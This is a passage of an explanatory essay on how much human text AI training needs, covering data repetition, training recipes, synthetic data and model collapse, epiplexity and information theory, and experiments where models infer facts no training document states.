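| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Training on the same data a few times works almost as well as training on new data. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion weights for four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. They also found that developers could replace up to half of the text with code without lowering scores on language tasks. They estimate that doubling a dataset by adding code and then training on it four times is about as good as having eight times as much text.

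The formula's serious flaw is that it implies extra passes over the data can never do harm. In practice, a model can overfit, meaning that it starts to memorise its training data and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left out runs where the loss had clearly risen.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly. For each repeated run, they found the amount of fresh data that gave a model of the same size the same loss. Tokens in the second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens then fell, reaching one half after about

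$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

passes, where $D$ is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and $N$ is the number of weights. At 20 tokens per weight, this is about 5.5 passes. The 4.5 repeats are then worth 2.25 fresh passes, so the data do the work of 3.25 times as much fresh text. Under the older formula, they would do the work of 4.9 times as much.

About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same data did worse than that single pass. The cost of repetition, measured against fresh data, rose almost in proportion to

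$$z = \frac{(R_p-1)N}{U},$$

where $R_p$ is the number of passes. A larger model therefore tolerates fewer passes through the same dataset. In their tests the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. For half a billion different tokens, they predict the lowest loss at 164 million weights and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, within the range they studied, any way of spending more computation makes the model worse.

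These results suggest that the factor of 16 is not a general limit. But Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and a different recipe can change how much repetition a model tolerates.

### Better recipes for the same data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. For their baseline, they used the usual training recipe with the best model size and number of passes over the data they could find. It reached a loss of about 3.75 nats per token before overfitting set in.

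The first change was to increase weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages memorisation. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Bigger models then kept improving, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. The second change was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Models that start from different random weights tend to pick up different patterns in the same data. With both changes, the estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17.

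The baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match that limit. It would need 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion weights each. The baseline already repeats its data, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition.

A modest reduction in loss can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose two recipes have losses $E + A_1/D^{\alpha}$ and $E + A_2/D^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. The first then needs $(A_1/A_2)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data as the second to reach the same loss, whatever the size of the dataset. Kim and colleagues found $\alpha$ between 0.23 and 0.24, so cutting the excess loss (the part above $E$) by about a third is enough to reduce the data needed by a factor of five.

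They tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a saving of about five times at every size. Their fitted curves have similar exponents and floors, which suggests that the saving would persist on larger datasets. But each curve is fitted to only four dataset sizes, and for the new recipes every point is itself an extrapolation. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be over 6,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

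Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold data saving for further training on mathematical text. Eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. Some of the saving comes from a poorly tuned baseline, because the comparison model used settings from an earlier paper. With 4 billion tokens, updating the weights after smaller batches of text alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

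Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas standard models predict only the next token. Each pass through a document therefore gives a diffusion model a different prediction task. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained both types on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. With 1.7 billion weights and a budget of about 1.5 trillion training tokens, or 150 passes through the data, the diffusion model overtook the standard one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also compares the two types, using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to measure how much each gains from repetition.

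Diffusion models' advantage over standard ones depends on having little data and a lot of computation, so it doesn't stretch every dataset by the same factor. Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models overtake standard ones later in training when there is more data, and earlier when the models are larger. For a dataset of many trillions of tokens, reaching that point could take an impractical amount of computation.

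Researchers also disagree about why diffusion helps. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to hiding random tokens, and reports that standard models do as well or better with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped standard models, but not enough to match diffusion models. If the first explanation is right, diffusion and Kim and colleagues' recipe prevent overfitting in similar ways, so combining them would save less data than multiplying their gains suggests.

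The largest claimed saving of data in training from scratch comes from NanoGPT Slowrun, a competition that began in 2026. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on computation, and the model with the lowest loss on new text wins. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by the organisers at Q Labs, reports that within a few weeks an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold saving. The ensemble has 180 weights for every training token, whereas under the Chinchilla law it would have one weight for every 20 tokens.

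Slowrun aims to find general methods that turn extra computation into data efficiency. Its dataset is about as small as the BabyLM Challenge's, but Samip, who runs Slowrun, said that it has nothing to do with how much language a child hears. The tenfold figure comes from the organisers themselves and is based on a dataset 16 times smaller than the largest that Kim and colleagues tested.

| Method | Data saved | Compared with | Different tokens used |
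| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited repetition, by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | Up to 16.4 times | One pass | 100 million to 178 billion |
| More weight decay | 2.1 times measured, 2.3 extrapolated | Tuned repetition | 200 million |
| More weight decay and ensembling | 3.75 times measured, 5.2 extrapolated | Tuned repetition | 200 million |
| Slowrun ensemble | 10 times | Standard model | 100 million |

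Even if the tenfold saving held at any scale, frontier models would need at least 5,000 times as much language as a person, by Patel's count.

### Text that models write

Models can also produce new training text far faster than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The usefulness of such text depends on how it is made.

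One method is to rewrite existing documents. A model might turn an encyclopedia article about tides into a dialogue, a set of exam questions and an explanation for children. The facts stay the same, but a model trained on all these versions is less likely to associate them with only one wording.

Another way to stretch the data is to add the reasoning that an author left out. Suppose a textbook goes directly from $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ to "so $x$ is 2 or 3". A model can insert the missing step, that the left side equals $(x-2)(x-3)$, and a new model can then train on the complete argument. The step adds no new facts, but it saves the new model some of the computation. However, the first model may insert a step that sounds plausible but is wrong.

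Kim and colleagues cite several papers that found data savings from training on text derived from the original data. Their own experiment shows that generated text can help even without a clever prompt. They had a model with 300 million weights generate text freely, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did much better than the first and roughly matched the limit they had estimated for infinitely large single models.

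This is surprising because the first model had no information about the world beyond the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that the process works like a hidden ensemble, in which the new model combines what the first one learned with what it learns by training from its own random starting point.

Reinforcement learning can add information that the original text didn't contain, but it depends on a reliable way to score answers. A program can run code or check a proof, so a model can make many attempts at these tasks and learn from those that succeed. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on generated geometry problems. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues judged that generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

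Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is only 0.1%, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this is why developers need so many examples from human experts, which raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

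### When generated text makes models worse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that training models indiscriminately on other models' output causes irreversible defects, beginning with the loss of rare content. This effect, called "model collapse", appeared in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model.

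When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, variety steadily declines, because anything lost in one round cannot return in a later one. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the surname Quill, and the first model learns how common surnames are from a random sample of 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no Quills, in which case neither that model nor any later one will produce the name. If the name survives the first round, it could be lost in a similar way in any later round.

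Keeping the original records in every training set prevents this, because each new model can still learn the name from them. Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by mixing generated text with all their real data. Villalobos and colleagues also cite several earlier papers in which mixing real and generated text, or making the generated text more varied, reduced the damage.

Models can train on generated text without collapsing. The risk of collapse is greatest when generated text replaces human text over several generations of models and nobody checks it. A checker can remove wrong answers but can't restore variety, because a model may keep producing correct solutions of the same type. Kim and colleagues tested only one generation, so their result doesn't show how much generated text a long series of models could safely use.

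The web is a harder case because developers can't always tell which pages a model wrote. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect data from genuine human interactions to become more valuable.

### Buying data one skill at a time

Developers can also pay people to produce new data. Patel argues that recent progress has come mostly from buying data for one skill after another, then using reinforcement learning to generate more examples of each. He points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers, and consultants to write sample market research. He says the industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

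Teaching a model new skills may take fairly few human-written tokens. If 300 experts each wrote 1,000 words a day for 200 days to teach a model one skill, they would produce about 80 million tokens. A thousand skills would take 80 billion, less than 0.1% of the 100 trillion usable tokens on the web. The expense comes from hiring experts, and most of the additional tokens come from the model's own attempts.

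Producing ordinary text on the scale of the web would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year. That is roughly as much as the usable part of the web contains, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Patel himself gives the main reason developers may not mind such inefficiency. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, because they could only work on one project at a time. Once a model has learned a skill, it can use it in billions of sessions. If the training cost $100 million and people used the skill in a billion sessions, it would add 10 cents to the cost of each session.

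This is a good reply to the claim that models needing a lot of data can't be useful or profitable. It is less convincing for AGI, because the cost can be spread only over tasks that developers foresaw and many people need. Patel notes that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. In Chollet's terms, a system that needs new expert examples for each such problem has only bought its skills with data.

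### What this does to a data requirement

Computation can partly replace human text, so a data requirement has to specify both the method and the amount of computation. Let $n(m, C)$ be the number of human-made tokens that method $m$ needs to reach an agreed standard with computation $C$. Increasing $C$ lowers $n$, but only to a limit that depends on $m$.

If developers use extra computation only to make an optimally trained model bigger, the Chinchilla law implies that they can reduce the data it needs by a factor of about ten at most. With better training recipes, extra computation could replace more data.

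At the extreme, $n$ can be zero. AlphaZero needed no human games to master chess, because the rules let a program generate games and determine who won. No known checker covers everything a general intelligence must be able to do, so AGI will probably require some human data. The amount depends partly on how many abilities a model can learn from checkable tasks and then apply elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

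The 300 trillion tokens are therefore neither a target that developers must reach nor a limit on what they can achieve.

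## How a model can get more out of data than information theory seems to allow

Training on rewritten text or on a model's own output can improve the next model, even when people have written nothing new. Information theory seems to rule this out, because a model's weights and any text it generates are computed from its training data, and no computation on a dataset can add information about the world. On this view, more computation can't make up for a lack of data.

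The theorem behind this objection is the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world and $X$ a dataset. Let $Y$ be the output of any computation on $X$, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with $W$. The mutual information $I(W;X)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Someone who already has $X$ learns nothing more about $W$ from $Y$, so $I(W;Y\mid X)=0$. The proof splits the joint information in two ways:

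$$I(W;Y) + I(W;X\mid Y) = I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y\mid X) = I(W;X)$$

$$I(W;X\mid Y)\ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(W;Y)\le I(W;X)$$

Suppose a witness reports the result of a coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. No analysis of the report can yield more, but a second, independent witness could add information.

The inequality applies to every possible algorithm, but $X$ has to include everything used to produce $Y$. When a model trained on the web rewrites a physics textbook, the new version can contain facts that the textbook lacked, because $X$ includes the web as well as the textbook.

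Similar theorems limit how much information the output itself can contain. A deterministic function can't increase Shannon entropy. It can increase Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the program that computes it, so a short program can't turn a simple input into a complex output.

### Facts that the data fix but a learner can't reach

These theorems measure information for an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone picks two random primes of 1,024 bits each and publishes only their product, $N$. An observer who hasn't seen $N$ has about 1,013 bits of uncertainty about the smaller prime. In Shannon's sense, $N$ removes all of that uncertainty, because it has only one pair of prime factors. But there are about $10^{305}$ candidate primes, and nobody has published a fast way to find the right pair on an ordinary computer. As far as anyone knows, an observer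 with limited computing power learns almost nothing about the smaller prime from $N$ except rough limits on its size.

Suppose someone with a very powerful computer finds the smaller prime and adds it to the dataset. The Shannon information stays the same, because $N$ already determined the prime, but the limited observer gains about 1,013 bits. This answers the objection without contradicting the inequality. The inequality sets an upper limit, and a learner far below that limit can get closer to it through computation alone.

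Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measure. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors the observer can use. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve on $Y$ without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest with $X$. The usable information, or V-information, is how much seeing $X$ lowers this loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

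Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time. Together the switches carry 1 bit of information about the light. A predictor that can read only one column from a table of the switch positions gets 0 bits, because either switch alone leaves the odds at 50%. Adding a column that records whether the switches differ raises the information this predictor can use from 0 bits to 1, even though the new column is computed from the other two.

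Unlike mutual information, V-information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. A limited observer can learn everything about $N$ from the two primes, but hardly anything about the smaller prime from $N$. V-information also lacks some convenient algebra, such as Shannon's rule that $H(X,Y)=H(X)+H(Y\mid X)$, which Xu and colleagues concede doesn't hold for it in general.

### Epiplexity

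V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer had to learn in order to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of what the observer learns. They start from three standard results that seem to conflict with experience:

- Deterministic processing can't create information. Yet mathematicians discover theorems by reasoning from axioms they already have.
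- Order makes no difference to the total. Learning $x$ and then $y$ gives as much information as learning $y$ and then $x$, but language models predict English better from left to right than backwards.
- A model that learns to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data, so it seemingly can't learn anything the process didn't use. But the author of a detective story can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while a model that predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from those clues. (This example comes from Ilya Sutskever.)

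To define their measure, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can assign a probability to a dataset $X$, and can generate samples like it, within a time limit $T$. From these they choose the program that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of the best program, $|P^{*}|$, and measures the structure in the data. The time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to record the data with that program's help, and measures whatever looks random to an observer limited to time $T$.

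Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If a program that models the coin as fair takes 50 bits, the tosses take another 1,000, for a total of 1,050. A program that models the bias might take 60 bits, but the tosses then take only 469, for a total of 529. If no other program gives a shorter total, the epiplexity is 60 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits.

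The time limit matters for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If the seed is 256 bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, even if it is a million bits long. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no reasonably fast program can predict their output much better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to such programs, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant, which means that a deterministic computation has created a lot of apparent randomness and almost no structure.

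An older measure called sophistication also separates structure from randomness, but it is defined for an observer with unlimited time. Such an observer can replace most complicated-looking objects with a short program that runs for a very long time, so little structure remains. It is also impossible to prove that a particular string has a sophistication above some fixed limit, typically a few thousand bits.

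### How to measure it

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They vary the size of the network and the amount of training to find the shortest total description for a given amount of computation. To measure $|P|$, they estimate how much information the training put into the weights. The size of the weight file would be a poor measure, because a large network trained on little data holds far less information than its file size suggests.

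The simpler estimate uses the loss curve. If $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on item $Z_i$, and $P_M$ is the final network, then

$$|P^{*}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right].$$

This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and it is nearly the same sum as the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over 200,000 tokens and then stays there, the area is 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes. Random data again give zero. On a simple repeating pattern, the loss might fall to zero within 100 tokens, which gives an area of only 500 bits.

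This estimate isn't rigorous. Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound on the difference, and a program of that length might not run within the time limit.

The stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates. The student doesn't need any particular text, only text that is typical of the teacher. *Requential Coding* (2026) explains a way to exploit this. The student produces candidate samples, the teacher accepts one, and the code records only which one it accepted. The cost of each step is roughly the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's:

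$$|P^{*}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \mathrm{KL}\left(P^{\text{teacher}}_i \,\|\, P^{\text{student}}_i\right).$$

If the teacher gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. When their probabilities match, the divergence is zero and the student has nothing left to learn from the teacher.

The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the strict one, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly in Finzi and colleagues' experiments. The strict method takes 2 to 10 times as long.

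### Short rules with a lot to learn

Cellular automata give a clear test of whether computation can create structure. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of results.

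| Rule | What happens in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Loss quickly falls to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Loss doesn't fall | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Loss keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the original row has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the network can't predict it. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and a network can gradually learn how they behave. Rules 30 and 54 are both eight bits long and differ in only two of those bits, so the length of a rule is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its output.

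More computation can also lower epiplexity. In another test with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out 16 intermediate stages. With limited computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that worked in stages did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, where a simple underlying program would usually take too long to run.

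AlphaZero is a more familiar example of a model learning a lot from short rules. It reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The program plays against itself, using the network to look ahead, then adjusts the network to better predict the moves this search selected and who won. According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training program is also short, but the networks have tens of millions of weights. They believe the weights hold megabytes of information, though they didn't measure AlphaZero's epiplexity.

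An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the rules of a game like chess would have almost nothing left to learn, because a short program can follow every line of play to its end and choose the best move. That computation grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a player with limited time needs to know about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. AlphaZero used computation to turn consequences of the rules into knowledge that a fast program can use.

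Mathematics is similar. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper (dated 2025, a year too early), considers all theorems that the proof checker Lean would accept. A short program can list them by trying every possible string, but anyone with limited time does better by also storing results that many proofs use.

Chess and mathematics are unusually favourable cases because the rules or axioms determine the answers the learner is looking for. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a market simulator. A model can learn about crises from the simulator's output because it doesn't have the simulator's code. If it did, the epiplexity of the output could collapse. Either way, the data processing inequality means that the simulator can't supply more information about real markets than its builders put in.

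### When a predictor must learn more than the generator

Finzi and colleagues also tested the detective-story argument. They applied four steps of rule 30 to rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The network had to guess the hidden cells, which the program that made the data never had to do. The computation the network needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if it was trying every combination (32 for five cells) and ruling out those that didn't fit the part of the result it had already seen. The network's epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells.

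In an easier version, the data were sequences of eight symbols, together with a table of how likely each symbol was to follow another. When part of the table was missing, the network learned to read the rest and to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, though the generator had never estimated anything. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the table was complete or entirely missing, because the network needed both skills.

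In these experiments, the data contained no example of the reasoning that the network learned. The best program for predicting data can be larger than the program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much larger, but they haven't proved it.

### The same games in a different order

Finzi and colleagues prove that the order of data affects its time-bounded entropy, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. They also tested this with eight steps of the rule 30 cellular automaton. Networks that predicted the final state from the initial state reached the Shannon entropy, the lowest possible loss, but networks that predicted in the opposite direction never did.

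They then wrote out a large collection of chess games in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final board, which can be worked out from the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million weights on about 5 billion tokens. With enough computation, the board-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning it was harder to predict but the network learned more from it.

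The extra structure helped on one of two later tasks. After further training on 50,000 examples, both networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This supports the idea that it had learned more about positions, though it may simply have been more familiar with the task's format. The judging task presents a board with no moves before it, as the board-first network had seen throughout its training. The other network had only ever seen a board after a full list of moves.

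### Text and images

Language models often transfer to tasks far from their training data, while models trained on images usually transfer less broadly. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this is because text contains more learnable structure. They compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, using networks of up to 160 million weights. Text had the most learnable structure (epiplexity), and the pictures had the least, although they contained the most information in total. Over 99% of that information was effectively random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

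For larger datasets they used scaling laws. If a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens has a data penalty of $(D_0/D)^{\beta}$ after training on $D$ tokens, then with unlimited computation the loss-curve estimate approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}.$$

The constants they list give these figures for a trillion tokens of each kind:

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Structure as a share of the total |
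| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 11 GB | 333 GB | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 GB | 416 GB | 0.15% |
| Images, as compressed codes | 1.7 GB | 600 GB | 0.3% |
| Video, as compressed codes | 0.9 GB | 208 GB | 0.4% |

Text therefore has 6 to 18 times as much structure per token as the images. But a text token and a pixel are very different units, so the ratio depends partly on how the data are divided up. The table uses the 2022 Chinchilla constants for text. The 2024 refit gives about 9 GB instead of 11. The refit changes the Direct Approach's result much more because that approach, unlike this calculation, depends on a loss extremely close to the irreducible one.

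The formula also gives a rough value for $e$, the number of bits a learner extracts from each item. For text, $e$ averages about 0.09 bits per token over the first trillion tokens. Ten times as much text yields about five times as much structure, so the average over 10 trillion tokens falls to about 0.05 bits. These values aren't enough to determine how much data AGI needs, because epiplexity includes all structure, whether or not it is relevant.

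### Does more structure make a better model?

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task. A model could learn a great deal from a billion chess games and be no better at diagnosing illness. They hope that learning more structure gives a model more parts it can reuse. In support, they reanalysed a method called ADO, which favours training data on which the loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion weights did better on seven tasks after training with ADO than with ordinary sampling, and the data ADO selected had higher epiplexity.

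In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the link between epiplexity and later performance largely untested. The team, which included two people who had worked on the original paper, trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks. With only five data points, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99.

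They then chose training data to increase epiplexity directly. For models with 1.3 billion weights, this method reached an average accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for ADO and 42.2% for ordinary sampling. At 124 million weights, its advantage over ADO was only 0.1 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. They also report that a model did better when trained on text from a generator they had rewarded for raising epiplexity.

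*PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides broader evidence from 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to produce models that later predicted Wikipedia text better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Time-bounded entropy had almost no relationship with how well the models predicted the text. Epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, the final version gave better models than an earlier version with higher epiplexity. Epiplexity may therefore help developers choose between broad kinds of data, but may not be precise enough to fine-tune a dataset.

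Epiplexity is also awkward to use during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of measuring it gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data. Su and colleagues had to rely on approximations based on recent losses.

The theory also has gaps. Finzi and colleagues prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is only about 40. The gigabytes in the table come from measurements and fitted curves, and no theorem rules out a much shorter program that does the same work in the same time.

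*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity. It measures how much structure a limited observer could extract in principle, but not the resources needed to learn that structure. The best program within the time limit may be one that no known training method would find.

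## Experiments in which models infer facts that no training document states

Data can contain structure that no practical training method would find, so researchers test what real models recover. They choose a fact, train a model on documents that only hint at it, and then ask the model about it. Drawing conclusions from facts that appear in the training data but not in the prompt is usually called out-of-context reasoning. Owain Evans's definition, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), also requires that the model not write out its reasoning. The inference then happens either inside the network as it answers or during training, as the network finds a more compact way to represent its data.

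### Why prediction rewards finding a hidden cause

Suppose a model has to learn, to the nearest 100 km, the distances from an unnamed city to 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so each distance has about 180 possible values and takes about 7.5 bits to memorise. All 500 take about 3,750 bits.

A model that already knows where the 500 cities are, and how distance depends on position, could store the unnamed city's position instead of the distances. Picking out one 100 km square on the Earth's surface takes about 16 bits. If each distance includes a random error of up to 200 km, recording each error takes about 2 bits, so the total is only about 1,100 bits. The model could also use the position to predict distances to cities that the training data never mentioned, which it couldn't do from memorised distances.

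The shortest way to describe many related observations is to use the hidden cause they share. But training doesn't search for the shortest description, so a model may memorise the numbers instead.

### Translation without a dictionary

An early demonstration used word vectors. A program can assign each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Monday" is near "Tuesday", and "cat" is near "dog". The vectors for a language form a cloud of points, and the clouds for English and Spanish have similar shapes, largely because their speakers write about the same world.

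Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used these shapes to translate words without a dictionary or any translated text. They looked for a rotation that would lay the English cloud on top of the Spanish one. One part of their program adjusted the rotation, while another tried to guess which language each point came from. When the guesses became unreliable, the clouds roughly matched. The program then paired up words that were each other's nearest neighbours and calculated the best rotation for those pairs:

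$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I}\ \sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of an English word and $y_i$ is that of its provisional Spanish partner. The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ means that $W$ can rotate or reflect the cloud but can't stretch it. This restriction matters because a flexible enough transformation could make any two clouds match. A rotation of 300-dimensional vectors has only 44,850 free parameters, while the vectors of 50,000 words contain 15 million numbers, so a close match is unlikely to be an accident.

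The program's first choice was correct for about 82% of test words from English to Spanish, roughly the same as for a method that started with a 5,000-word dictionary. It was correct for about 33% from English to Chinese, compared with 43% for the dictionary method. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) reported in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that the dictionary-free method got almost nothing right between English and Finnish or Estonian, and did badly when the texts in the two languages covered different subjects.

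Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to whole passages in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Search systems often use a model that turns each passage into one vector, called a text embedding. Two such models give the same passage vectors that look unrelated. Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the models without having both vectors for any passage. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones (1 would mean the same direction), and the researchers matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without a mistake. They warn that someone who stole only the vectors from a database could learn a lot about the documents behind them.

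These results show that the relations between items can be enough to identify the items. They are weaker evidence that all learners discover the same structure in the world, because embedding models tend to have similar designs and train on overlapping web text.

### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) is the most thorough test of whether a language model can combine scattered hints. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short statements for each of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), which were identified only by number. A typical statement gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney, or said that City 50337 lay north of Kinshasa. The known cities used for comparison were all at least 2,000 km from the numbered city, so the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour.

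The researchers then asked which city City 50337 was, and ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked for a common food in the city, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. No training example mentioned food or countries, or asked what a code stood for.

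Treutlein and colleagues designed four other tasks to rule out particular explanations of this success.

| Task | What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | One distance or direction | Which city a code stood for | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of one flip | How often the coin landed heads | Detected the direction of a bias, but reported its size poorly |
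| Functions | One input and its output | The rule, such as $x + 14$ | Wrote correct code for most simple rules |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the rule | Which two rules were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden values was odd | Whether each value was 0 or 1 | Gave the correct value a probability of 80% |

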